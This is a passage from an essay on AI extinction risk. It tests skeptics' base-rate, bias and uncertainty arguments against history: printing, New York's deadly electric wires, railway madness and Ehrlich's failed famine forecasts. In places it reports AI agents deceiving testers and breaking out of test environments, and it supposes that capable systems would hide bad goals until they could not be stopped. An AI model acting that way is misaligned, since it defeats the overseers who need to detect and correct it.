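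The induction is weakest at the third premise, that AI warnings are the same kind of thing as the earlier ones. One of Alexander's readers thought that fears about jobs and misinformation fit the pattern of moral panics well enough, but that the pattern didn't explain the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, who know the technology as insiders. The closest parallel the reader could find was the Manhattan Project scientists' alarm about their own bomb.

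A more modest induction is still reasonable. Experts have repeatedly predicted that some new development would end civilization, and civilization has not ended, so people who hear another such prediction should start out doubtful and ask for strong, specific evidence. Landau-Taylor recommends something close to this. How doubtful they should be at first depends on which past cases they count, and a writer who only lists those cases has not examined the evidence about AI.

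### The psychology of doom

If so many people expected disasters that never came, perhaps something about people explains it. The argument from bias goes like this:

1. People tend to expect doom whether or not there is any real danger.
2. That tendency is enough to explain why some people think AI may kill everyone.
3. If people would hold a belief with or without the danger, their holding it is no evidence of the danger.
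4. Therefore, the warnings about AI, and the probabilities that come with them, are no evidence of danger.

In *AI Apocalypse Redux*, Michael Shermer (2026), who founded Skeptic magazine, supports the first premise with a story about evolution. His subtitle sums up the history of doom forecasts by describing the end of the world as "always near but never here." To explain why people keep expecting it, he imagines Lucy, a human ancestor in Africa three million years ago, hearing a rustle in the grass that could be the wind or a predator. If she mistakes the wind for a predator, a false positive, she loses almost nothing by moving away, but if she mistakes a predator for the wind, a false negative, she may be eaten. Shermer argues that evolution therefore favored individuals who treated most rustles as dangerous, and that their descendants see patterns and hidden enemies where there are none.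 He calls the tendency to find patterns in both noise and real signals "patternicity."

The behavior he describes is real. B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at random moments, and the birds began repeating whatever they had been doing when it came, such as turning in circles. Koichi Ono ran a similar test on people, who had three levers and received points whether or not they pulled them. But seeing a pattern in random rewards is very different from overestimating the risk of extinction. The same tendency can also produce false comfort, as when someone sees a string of failed prophecies and concludes that prophecies of doom always fail.

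Lucy's story also creates a problem for the argument, because we should expect a creature that handles a rare and terrible danger well to have a long record of false alarms. Suppose that being eaten is 100 times as bad for Lucy as the effort of moving away. She should then move whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 percent. If the chance is 2 percent each time, 98 of every 100 alarms will be false, and she will still be right to act on every one.

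That defense of caution works only when the precaution itself does little harm, and Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. He cites the imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the belief that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, which the United States used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. He adds that people can worry about only so many things at once, and that those who believe humanity is finished may stop trying to save it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. These harms matter for policy, but they don't bear on whether the danger exists.

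Pinker's account of the bias relies less on evolution than Shermer's. He cites the availability bias, which leads people to judge an event likely if they can easily picture it, and the negativity bias, which gives bad possibilities extra weight. He adds that commentators have a social incentive to predict disaster, because it makes them seem serious and responsible, while calmer commentators seem naive. He also points out that the plot is familiar from Prometheus, Pandora, Frankenstein and more than 250 Hollywood films about human arrogance and its punishment, so a story about machines that destroy their makers feels plausible before anyone has examined it.

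#### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

These arguments came up again in autumn 2026. On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous." Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that debates before an audience reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander warmly and denied having insulted him, but stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He also wrote that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person." That principle is fair, and it limits the argument from bias, which is about the people who hold an idea.

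Alexander replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker had objected that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level.

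Alexander then listed failed predictions of Pinker's own. By Alexander's account, Pinker had repeatedly doubted since 2019 that language models would become much smarter than they already were. In 2022, models struggled with simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that their successors would still fail at this, while Alexander expected them to succeed, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By the time of the letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

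The list shows that skeptics of AI have a poor record too, at least on how capable it would become. Alexander picked the examples, so his own objection to the coffee story could be raised against them, though these examples concern AI itself and the person he was arguing with. He concludes only that nobody has a convincing reason to think progress will stop at or just below the human level. Pinker's errors about arithmetic do not settle whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

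Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on November 23. It begins with a passage from "AI 2027," a forecast that Alexander helped write. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He also notes that the authors' most likely year when they published was 2027, which was about six weeks away when his essay appeared. The killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute that part.

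By then the two men disagreed less than their tone suggested. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, concluded that they agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree about what intelligence is and whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction.

#### Where the percentages come from

Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points," a phrase Robbins quotes. Shermer invited Pinker onto his podcast that same week, and *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026) asks in its introduction where "those precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction" come from. Pinker had argued in 2018 that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often humanity dies out, so a figure such as 0.01 or 0.001 is "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." He argues that statistics on past wars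 or cyberattacks don't help much because the most extreme events are too few and too irregular to fit a reliable curve. He thinks the resulting guesses tend to be too high, for the psychological reasons above.

Several writers made similar complaints after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his figure of more than 10 percent. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who can't keep track of all the complications "just make up a number." P(doom) is industry shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific when no data support it. Such numbers also change easily as people repeat them. Shendruk first quotes Hubinger correctly as speaking of the next decade, but later describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity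 by 2030.

The critics are right that nobody measured these probabilities. Readers would be mistaken to treat "10 percent" here like the same figure in a weather forecast, which forecasters can check against thousands of past days. But the same objection applies to low numbers. No data support 0.1 percent either, and "preposterous" expresses a degree of confidence as "one in three" does. Pinker himself uses a probability for a one-time event when he compares Alexander's estimate with the chance that Marco Rubio wins the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market for that figure. Equating the two kinds of estimate is not quite fair to Pinker, because nomination markets can build up a record over many elections, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Still, the example shows that the difficulty with extinction estimates is the lack of feedback rather than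 the uniqueness of the event.

#### Complacency, and causes of belief

The usual reply to the first premise is that people also ignore dangers that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix, a point Alexander made in his post about coffee. Pinker has good evidence that people overrate vivid dangers, but there is also good evidence that smokers and governments underrated tobacco. Correcting for bias requires knowing whether people worry too much or too little about AI, which is the question in dispute, and a general study of human nature will not answer it.

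The second premise, that everyone is prone to expect doom, might explain why some people in every generation predict catastrophe. It does not explain why many AI researchers expect it from their own work when most experts in other technologies do not. Pinker could answer that stories about rebellious robots prepared people to fear AI more than other technologies. That is possible, but it is a claim about specific people and needs evidence, such as a finding that researchers who grew up with these stories give higher estimates of the risk than those who did not.

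Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it may look. Suppose a woman has been anxious about cancer since her mother died of it, and one day she finds a lump. Her family history may fully explain her fear, and her fear may be no evidence that she is ill, but a doctor will still examine the lump. Similarly, explaining why Hubinger or Alexander expects disaster can remove the warning's value as evidence, but it cannot show that AI is safe. Doubting Coxon's motives has the same limit.

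Shermer's own essay follows the right order, checking whether a suspicion is true before explaining why people held it. In November 2026, Microsoft, several large banks, American air traffic control and a classified intelligence network all suffered outages within days of one another, and some people suspected a single hidden enemy, perhaps an AI. Shermer rejects this suspicion because he looked at the causes of the outages, which included a software bug at Microsoft, overloaded equipment during router upgrades in the air traffic system and scheduled maintenance on the intelligence network. He then turns to why people suspected an enemy, which he thinks is explained by the human taste for patterns.

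Pinker, too, has arguments about AI itself. He thinks people who fear a power-hungry machine confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, two traits that evolution combined in humans but that designers need not combine. He also finds it odd to imagine engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Critics dispute both claims, but the claims are about the danger of AI, and their strength doesn't depend on whether past technology fears were false alarms.

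### Nobody foresaw printing

In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI pile "one dubious assumption after another" into a long chain of abstract reasoning, and added that his own view was close to Pinker's. The complaint has some mathematical basis. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. That is still higher than Hubinger's minimum, so a long chain is more a reason to distrust near-certainty than to dismiss the risk.

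Cowen's own argument is more radical, because he doubts that anyone can reason about the matter at all. He made it in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). It has roughly this form:

1. Nobody at the start of printing, fossil fuels or the use of fire foresaw what they would eventually bring.
2. AI is a change of the same magnitude, so nobody can foresee what it will bring.
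3. When nobody can foresee what a technology will bring, every specific scenario is unlikely.
4. Extinction is a specific scenario.
5. Therefore, extinction by AI is unlikely.

Cowen connects the printing press with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but says that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He likewise expects AI to disrupt most people's lives but do more good than harm. He rejects detailed arguments about how it might kill everyone. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response," he writes, and he calls extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future that people imagine. He also suspects that the longer people discuss the subject, the more likely destruction seems to them, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together.

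Alexander answered within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine." He compared AI to an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers see approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was about to happen. Since Cowen had not explained how uncertainty makes extinction unlikely, Alexander considered three possibilities.

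Cowen might mean that things that could kill all of humanity almost never do, and that only strong evidence should move anyone from that low base rate. But there is no record of alien starships or of machines smarter than people, so any base rate has to come from other cases. Counting major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, suggests a low risk, while counting the early human species that a more intelligent successor replaced suggests a high one.

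Or he might mean that extinction is unlikely because it is just one of many possible outcomes. Counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely, as with the faces of a die, and nobody has shown that about futures with AI. If someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, and killing everyone is one of them, the chance would seem to be 1 percent. Adding another hundred, such as buying uranium or handing out cookies because their religion requires it, would halve that figure without making the Earth any safer.

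Or he might mean that people should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. No one had yet studied the matter, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also disputes the first premise in his reply to Cowen's post. He thinks people can predict the broad results of a great change even when they can't predict the details. Someone who watched the first humans use fire could have guessed that they would control more and more of nature, at the expense of other animals. The Greek myth of Prometheus contains much the same prediction, since the gods forbid humans fire for fear of losing their own position. Someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have guessed that industrial countries would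 dominate the others.

This matters for the fourth premise because it is unclear how specific a prediction of extinction is. "An AI will release a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030" is very specific, and Cowen is right to think it unlikely. "Humans will lose control of the future to something more capable than they are" could come true in a huge number of ways. Mowshowitz holds that this second claim needs few details, because systems that are smarter and faster than people, that can copy themselves, and that somebody has given a goal will end up in control unless people prevent it. He thinks the good futures are the specific ones, because many things have to go right to reach them.

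One of his readers added that Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting distant effects to dismiss technical claims about immediate ones. An engineer in the 1950s could have warned that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power would change politics. A warning that a training method produces deceptive systems is more like the engineer's warning than a political forecast.

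In his reply, Mowshowitz argues that true agnosticism would be terrifying, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing that humans value. But AI companies train systems on human writing and keep the ones that people find useful, so they are not picking a mind at random. Most possible arrangements of steel would fall down, yet engineers can build bridges because they choose the arrangement. Mowshowitz's case therefore depends on the claim that training will fail to control the goals of very capable systems, and that claim needs evidence about the systems.

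Cowen also makes a practical argument. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, international agreement is out of reach, and it is better for the United States than for China to lead in AI. "So we should take the plunge," he concludes. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone will have to fly one day, that is a reason to work on airplane safety first. This part of the dispute is about policy and does not settle how likely extinction is.

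#### What ignorance would justify

Alexander proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. His example is the meaningless statement "bloxors are greeblic." He argues that anyone who gives a different number must know something and should say what it is. His own estimate for extinction by AI was 33 percent at the time, which he said he had reached after a lot of thought.

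The rule contradicts itself. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors should, by the rule, give 50 percent to "bloxors are greeblic and heavy" and 50 percent to "bloxors are greeblic and not heavy." The two statements can't both be true, so the chance that one or the other is true is 100 percent. If either is true, bloxors are greeblic, so the chance of that must also be 100 percent, but the rule puts it at 50 percent. Total ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, whether 50 percent or Cowen's low figure.

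Nobody is that ignorant about AI. People know something about how companies build it, what it can do and how it sometimes misbehaves, and they know that humanity has survived a great deal. But they have no agreed way to combine these facts, and that uncertainty is a reason to avoid both very high and very low estimates. Cowen's argument is therefore a good one against Yudkowsky's near-certainty but a poor one against Hubinger, who says "more than 10 percent" and so has already allowed for being wrong.

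Suppose a reader can't decide between two accounts of AI. In the first, the people giving the warnings broadly understand the danger, and the chance of extinction is 20 percent. In the second, they are confused, and the chance is 0.1 percent. If the reader thinks the two accounts are equally likely, the overall chance of extinction is about 10 percent. If the reader gives the first account only a 10 percent chance of being right, the overall chance is still about 2 percent. To get close to 0.1 percent, the reader would have to be almost certain that the first account is wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain while also believing that nobody can foresee what AI will do.

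## Fears about printing and electricity compared with a prediction of extinction

Casual versions of the base-rate objection often mention printing, trains or electricity. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, said at The New York Times' DealBook Summit that people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Historians know a good deal about how people reacted to these technologies, so readers can check what their critics feared, what happened next, and how closely those fears resemble the claim that AI could kill everyone.

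### What counts as a technology panic

In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen described a pattern he called a moral panic. A person, group or thing comes to seem a threat to a society's values, and people describe it in crude stereotypes. Editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and propose remedies. Eventually the concern fades or sinks out of sight. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) applies this idea to inventions. She defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a certain technology.

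She begins with radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

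Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, often because they blame it for something that already troubles them, such as teenage violence. Politicians win attention by promising to act, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they repeat their predecessors' questions about addiction and aggression. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. By this account, people stopped worrying about radio because they had started worrying about television, and nobody had to prove that radio was harmless, so the fading of a fear does not show that it was mistaken.

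Two recent papers support parts of this account. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people are less likely to think an innovation corrupts the young if they have personal experience with it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade, as worries about early portable cameras did. Both papers are about everyday harms, such as corrupted teenagers and lost privacy. The 2023 paper also warns that its finding need not calm anyone's fears about a particular new technology.

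Orben's definition covers both justified and unjustified worry. Skeptics of AI risk need a stricter one, in which a technology panic is widespread alarm out of proportion to the harm the technology does. But nobody can apply that definition without knowing how much harm there will be, so a columnist who calls the AI warnings a panic has already assumed that they are exaggerated. Orben's cases also differ from the AI warnings in that they are mostly about children and entertainment. She notes that the critics in such episodes tend to think themselves immune, whereas the researchers who warn about AI expect to die along with everyone else.

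People can judge a warning by indirect signs before the outcome is known. A warning is more credible if it explains how the harm would happen and if that kind of harm has already begun on a small scale. Agreement from people who understand the technology and have nothing to gain also makes it more credible. It is less credible if the alarm grows with news coverage while the evidence stays the same. These signs can mislead, as they did with electricity.

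### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by the early 1450s. About twenty years later Filippo de Strata, a friar in Venice who copied manuscripts, urged the city's ruler to act against the printers. He complained that they were ignorant men who filled books with errors, that their cheap editions of Latin love poetry corrupted the young, and that they were taking work from scribes. The German abbot Johannes Trithemius was milder. He wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 and then had it printed. In it he told monks to keep copying by hand because the work was good for their souls. He also thought that writing on parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book perhaps two hundred.

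Trithemius was wrong about paper, since many books from the 1490s are still in good condition. De Strata was right that scribes would lose work. Church leaders had a larger fear, that printers would spread heresy, and from their point of view they were right. In 1515 a church council ordered printers to get approval for every book. Two years later Martin Luther wrote his theses against the sale of indulgences, and printers went on to sell hundreds of thousands of copies of his pamphlets.

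Much worse things followed, including more than a century of fighting between Catholics and Protestants. The last of their great wars, the Thirty Years' War, killed several million people. Printers also sold the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer that first appeared in the 1480s and went through many editions. European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft.

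Historians are careful about how much of this violence they blame on the press. The followers of Jan Hus fought a religious war in Bohemia in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything, and the princes who fought after Luther also wanted land and power. The worst witch trials came about a century after Kramer's book, and printers sold attacks on the trials as well as manuals for conducting them. The press made it cheap to spread ideas of every kind, and historians cannot test what would have happened in the sixteenth century without it.

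Printing is a poor example of a false alarm, which is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. Several of the critics' complaints about the press were accurate, and hardly anyone warned of the greatest harms. A reader of the AI newsletter Transformer commented that the monk who distrusted the press was "in a sense" correct, because printing did transform his way of life. At most, the case supports one of the skeptics' arguments, Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee the results of a major technology. It does not support the claim that feared harms fail to arrive.

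### New York's electric wires

Some nineteenth-century fears of electricity were foolish. Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) describes a character in a novel by Giovanni Verga who blames the telegraph for a drought, on the word of a village pharmacist who knows nothing about telegraphs either. The essay's other main example of technophobia is the "wire panic" in New York, where the wires were in fact killing people.

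The trouble began with arc lamps, very bright street lights that ran on high voltage. The Brush Electric Light Company opened a station to power them in Manhattan in 1880, and by 1886 the city had more than 1,500 arc lamps. According to a local history from the City University of New York, companies hung their wires from poles because burying them cost much more, and rival companies seldom shared poles. Wires for telegraphs, telephones, burglar alarms and stock tickers ran above the same streets. When the city ordered companies to bury their wires, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won court injunctions against the order. Meanwhile the insulation decayed in the weather, and a normally harmless telegraph wire that touched a bare lighting wire could become deadly many blocks away.

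John Feeks, a lineman for Western Union, died that way on October 11, 1889. He was working on telegraph wires above a lunchtime crowd when he touched one that carried high voltage. His body hung in the wires and smoldered for most of an hour. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights shut off, and three days after the accident much of Manhattan went dark, as the historian Jill Jonnes recounts in *New York City's First Blackout* (2004).

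Electric wires were a real danger in New York City, but a small one compared with others there. In 1890 the Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* reported an official list of 116 people killed by electric-lighting wires across the United States in nine years, including 25 in New York City in the last two. Experts thought the national total was closer to 200. A trade paper, the Electrician, said interested parties had spread exaggerated reports. New York had about 1.5 million people, so by the official count the wires killed roughly one resident in 120,000 each year. George Westinghouse, whose company sold high-voltage systems, pointed out that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in a year when electricity killed five.

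But the number of deaths was rising. Eleven days after Feeks died, the electrical engineer Harold P. Brown wrote to Thomas Edison with a count of deaths from electric lighting: 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought his list included little more than half of the true number. Brown had a side in the dispute, so his figures need some caution. Most of these deaths were avoidable. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines.

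#### Edison against Westinghouse

Brown sided with Edison, whose company was losing business to Westinghouse. Edison's company sold direct current, which flows in one direction, at a voltage too low to carry power far, so it needed a power station within about a mile of each customer. Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer, so one station could serve a much larger area through thinner, cheaper wires.

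Brown campaigned to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have made it almost useless for sending power over a distance. In July 1888, he publicly gave a dog shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current at Columbia College, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics said the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone. That December, Westinghouse protested in a letter to the New York Post that reports of a later experiment at Edison's laboratory would mislead readers and injure "very extensive vested interests." Brown denied working for Edison, but in August 1889 the New York Sun published letters stolen from his office, which showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the first electric chair.

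After Feeks's death, Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison to ask for an article. Bryce wanted it within days because, according to Edison's letter to him, he expected that the public would "probably have forgotten too much" by the next issue. Edison responded with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), which cited nearly a hundred deaths and explained how they happened. Vibration, air and moisture wear out the insulation, and then a high-voltage wire can make any telephone wire near it lethal. Edison said that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. He wanted the authorities to cap the voltage and appoint inspectors, as they had for steam boilers, and he personally wished to prohibit alternating current entirely. He described the low-voltage current that his own company sold as harmless.

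Edison was right that the wires were dangerous and that inspection would help, but wrong that alternating current could never be safe enough to use. It became the standard way to supply power, and by one account he told the son of a rival inventor in 1908, "Tell your father I was wrong." He had described the danger correctly and proposed a remedy that happened to suit his business. Readers in 1889 would have dismissed a real danger if they had looked only at his motives, and banned a valuable technology if they had trusted his expertise.

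#### The rules that followed

A court allowed the city to cut down the overhead lines in December 1889, and many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter. But few people wanted to go back to gas. Sullivan (1995) concludes in *Fearing electricity* that most New Yorkers feared electrical technology but found it impossible to give up.

Fires led to broader rules. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that one group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. Insurers began writing their own wiring standards, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, engineers, fire insurers, and telegraph and street-railway companies met in New York to agree on a single code, according to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules' *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests*. The National Board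 of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* appeared in 1897.

The wire scare closely fits Cohen's description of a moral panic. Newspapers called for company executives to face manslaughter charges, prominent people demanded action, and an editor expected the public to lose interest within weeks. The scare was also a response to wires that had killed people and would have killed more. An event can be both a moral panic and a justified warning, so showing that the alarm over AI looks like a panic would not show that AI is safe.

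### Who predicted the end of the world?

None of these critics of printing or electricity predicted human extinction. A writer who worries about AI took Guo's remark seriously and looked for credible people who had said that trains or electricity would end the world, but found none. The writer relied mostly on online keyword searches and a long exchange with a chatbot, which could easily have missed an obscure preacher who made such a prediction, but probably not a large group of leading engineers.

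Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain, and that many passengers had a hidden madness that might break out during a journey. Newspapers printed alarming stories about railway madmen, and some by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate compartment. The railway scare is a much better example of a technology panic than the New York wires, because experts took part and proposed a mechanism that turned out to be wrong. But people feared violent passengers, and nobody thought railways threatened the survival of the human race.

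Fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, are closer in scale to the warnings about AI. In 2008, a few months before the collider was due to start, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory replied that leading physicists had examined the danger and agreed there was none. The collider has run for years without harming anyone. Skeptics can fairly cite this as a failed prediction of doom, but it came from outsiders and the experts rejected it. AI experts disagree with each other, and some of the most prominent ones give the warning themselves.

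### Four points of comparison

| | Printing | New York's wires | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted harm** | Errors, immorality, heresy, lost work | Electrocutions and fires | Mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control |
| **Mechanism** | Cheap books reach readers whom nobody supervises | Worn insulation lets a lethal current into other wires | Training gives very capable systems goals that nobody intended |
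| **Did the builders share the fear?** | Little sign of it | Some did, mostly about rival systems | Many do, about their own systems |
| **Correction after harm began** | Slow and partial | Lights off in days, national rules in eight years | Impossible after extinction, disputed before it |

Lists of old fears usually don't separate how likely a harm is from how bad a mistake would be. The mechanism behind the harm and the opinions of the people building the technology help to show how likely it is. How bad a mistake would be depends on the size of the harm and the chance of correcting it.

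Extinction would be an enormously larger harm than the deaths from electric lighting. Even the higher estimate of those deaths was about 200 in nine years, in a country of some 60 million people. Skeptics can reasonably reply that a larger claim needs stronger evidence. They can also argue that people who overestimated small dangers are unlikely to be right about a gigantic one, but this does not apply to electric wires, because the people who feared them were right that the wires killed people.

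Edison's mechanism was far better established than the one behind the AI warnings. Any New Yorker could see the worn insulation, and coroners had examined the victims. For AI, researchers have observed only early steps, such as the agent's deception in the UK institute's test. The warnings depend on what a system powerful enough to take control from humans would do, and nobody has seen such a system. The mechanism behind railway madness was also plausible, and it had medical support, but it was imaginary. AI researchers have more evidence than those Victorian doctors had, but less than Edison had.

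The opinions of the people who build the technology are the strongest point in favor of the AI warnings. Edison warned about his competitor's product and called his own harmless, as a businessman would be expected to. Elihu Thomson's opinion is better evidence because his own company sold alternating current. He thought it too dangerous for homes and had the company delay selling it for home use until it had a safer transformer. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who warn about their own systems are more like Thomson than like Edison. They may still be exaggerating to attract investors or to encourage rules that would hurt smaller rivals, as some columnists suspect. But warning that a product may kill everyone is an unusual way to advertise it, and electricity companies generally did the opposite. United States Illuminating, for example, insisted in court that its lines were perfectly safe.

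The most important difference may be whether people could correct the harm. In New York, survivors could learn from each death, and the city could turn off the current while it decided what to do. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become obvious, people depend on it so much that it "is no longer easily controlled." New York's experience partly supports his argument. Residents could not give up electricity, but they could make it safer because wires do not move on their own.

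Skeptics who expect AI to follow the same course as electricity assume that its accidents will also start small and that people will notice them in time. The events of summer 2026 give this some support, because when models broke out of test environments, the companies found out and told the public. Those who warn of catastrophe answer that, unlike a faulty wire, a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them until nobody could stop it. Which side is right depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can monitor them, and the history of electricity provides no evidence about either.

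### Fears that came true

In *The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post, the blogger algon33 challenges the usual list of foolish fears and argues that past pessimists predicted real dangers better than most people assume. People warned that machines would put textile workers out of work, and the machines did. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now learn long poems by heart. algon33 makes the same point as Alexander about coffeehouses and extends the argument to social changes, such as the rise in divorce after the law made it easier.

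Some of these claims are much better supported than others. Textile workers certainly lost their jobs, but the post gives no evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Its examples are also selective, as the columnists' are. A skeptic can answer with warnings that proved completely wrong, such as the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would lead teenagers to Satanism. The post does refute the more careless claim that feared changes never happen.

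The skeptics' better answer is that the changes were worth having. In the post, algon33 agrees, writing that the old critics exaggerated the damage and missed the benefits, and that books and looms did far more good than harm. Cowen says the same of the printing press. A government that banned the power loom to protect weavers would have kept its people poorer, so this answer is persuasive on questions of policy.

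The argument that the harms came but the benefits outweighed them is different from the base-rate objection that the predicted harms did not come. Most people who make this judgment gained from the technology. An unemployed weaver in 1820 might have judged the power loom differently from his great-grandchildren, who could buy cheap shirts. The Transformer reader who defended the monk also objects that people accept old inventions because they grew up with them, and that humanity never decided together to adopt them.

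The benefits of AI may turn out to be worth the harm to jobs, schools or reading habits, as with earlier technologies, but they could not make up for extinction because no later generations would be alive to enjoy them.

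## Overpopulation as a forecast that failed

The failed forecast of overpopulation is a much better precedent for skeptics than fears about printing or electricity. In the late 1960s Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, and he explained how and when. Ehrlich was a respected scientist. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven published a paper on how butterflies and plants shape each other's evolution, and Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits them with pioneering the study of co-evolution. In 1966 Stanford made Ehrlich a full professor. Skeptics argue that if a warning from someone like him could fail so badly, the credentials of the people who warn about AI should not settle the matter either.

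### What Ehrlich predicted

In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), Ehrlich expected "vast famines" sometime between 1970 and 1985. In the first edition of *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968, he put them in the 1970s. In the revised edition (Ehrlich, 1968), he widened the period to the 1970s and 1980s and said that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs" governments started. He expected at least ten million people, mostly children, to starve each year in the 1970s, and called that a mere handful compared with the deaths to come before 2000.

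Paul Ehrlich was more careful in some passages than in others. American Vision, an advocacy site, quotes a page of the first edition of *The Population Bomb* where he wrote that massive famines would come by the early 1980s if the pessimists were correct, and that people should plan as if they were. But he also made wilder claims than any in the book's opening. CathNews NZ's *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015) reports his forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans.

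Ehrlich's reasoning began with compound growth. If births exceed deaths by 20 per thousand people each year, the population grows by 2 percent a year. It doubles in about 35 years rather than 50, because the added people have children too. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The world was growing at about that rate in 1968, and many poor countries were growing faster. A country that doubles its population in 25 years must double its food, roads, electricity and teachers in the same time just to avoid becoming poorer. Ehrlich believed that farmers in poor countries were already falling a little further behind population growth every year.

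He knew that birth rates had fallen in Europe, Japan and North America as they industrialized, a change called the demographic transition, but he saw no sign of it in poor countries. He compared people who celebrated small drops in the birth rate to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and concludes that spring is coming.

### What happened

Estimates vary widely, but famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, so Ehrlich's figure was at least twenty times too high. A defender could also count the many children who were weakened by chronic hunger and then died of ordinary infections, which would make the toll much larger. But Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, and that claim is harder to defend, because the rate fell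 from about 13 deaths per thousand people in the late 1960s to about 9 in 1990.

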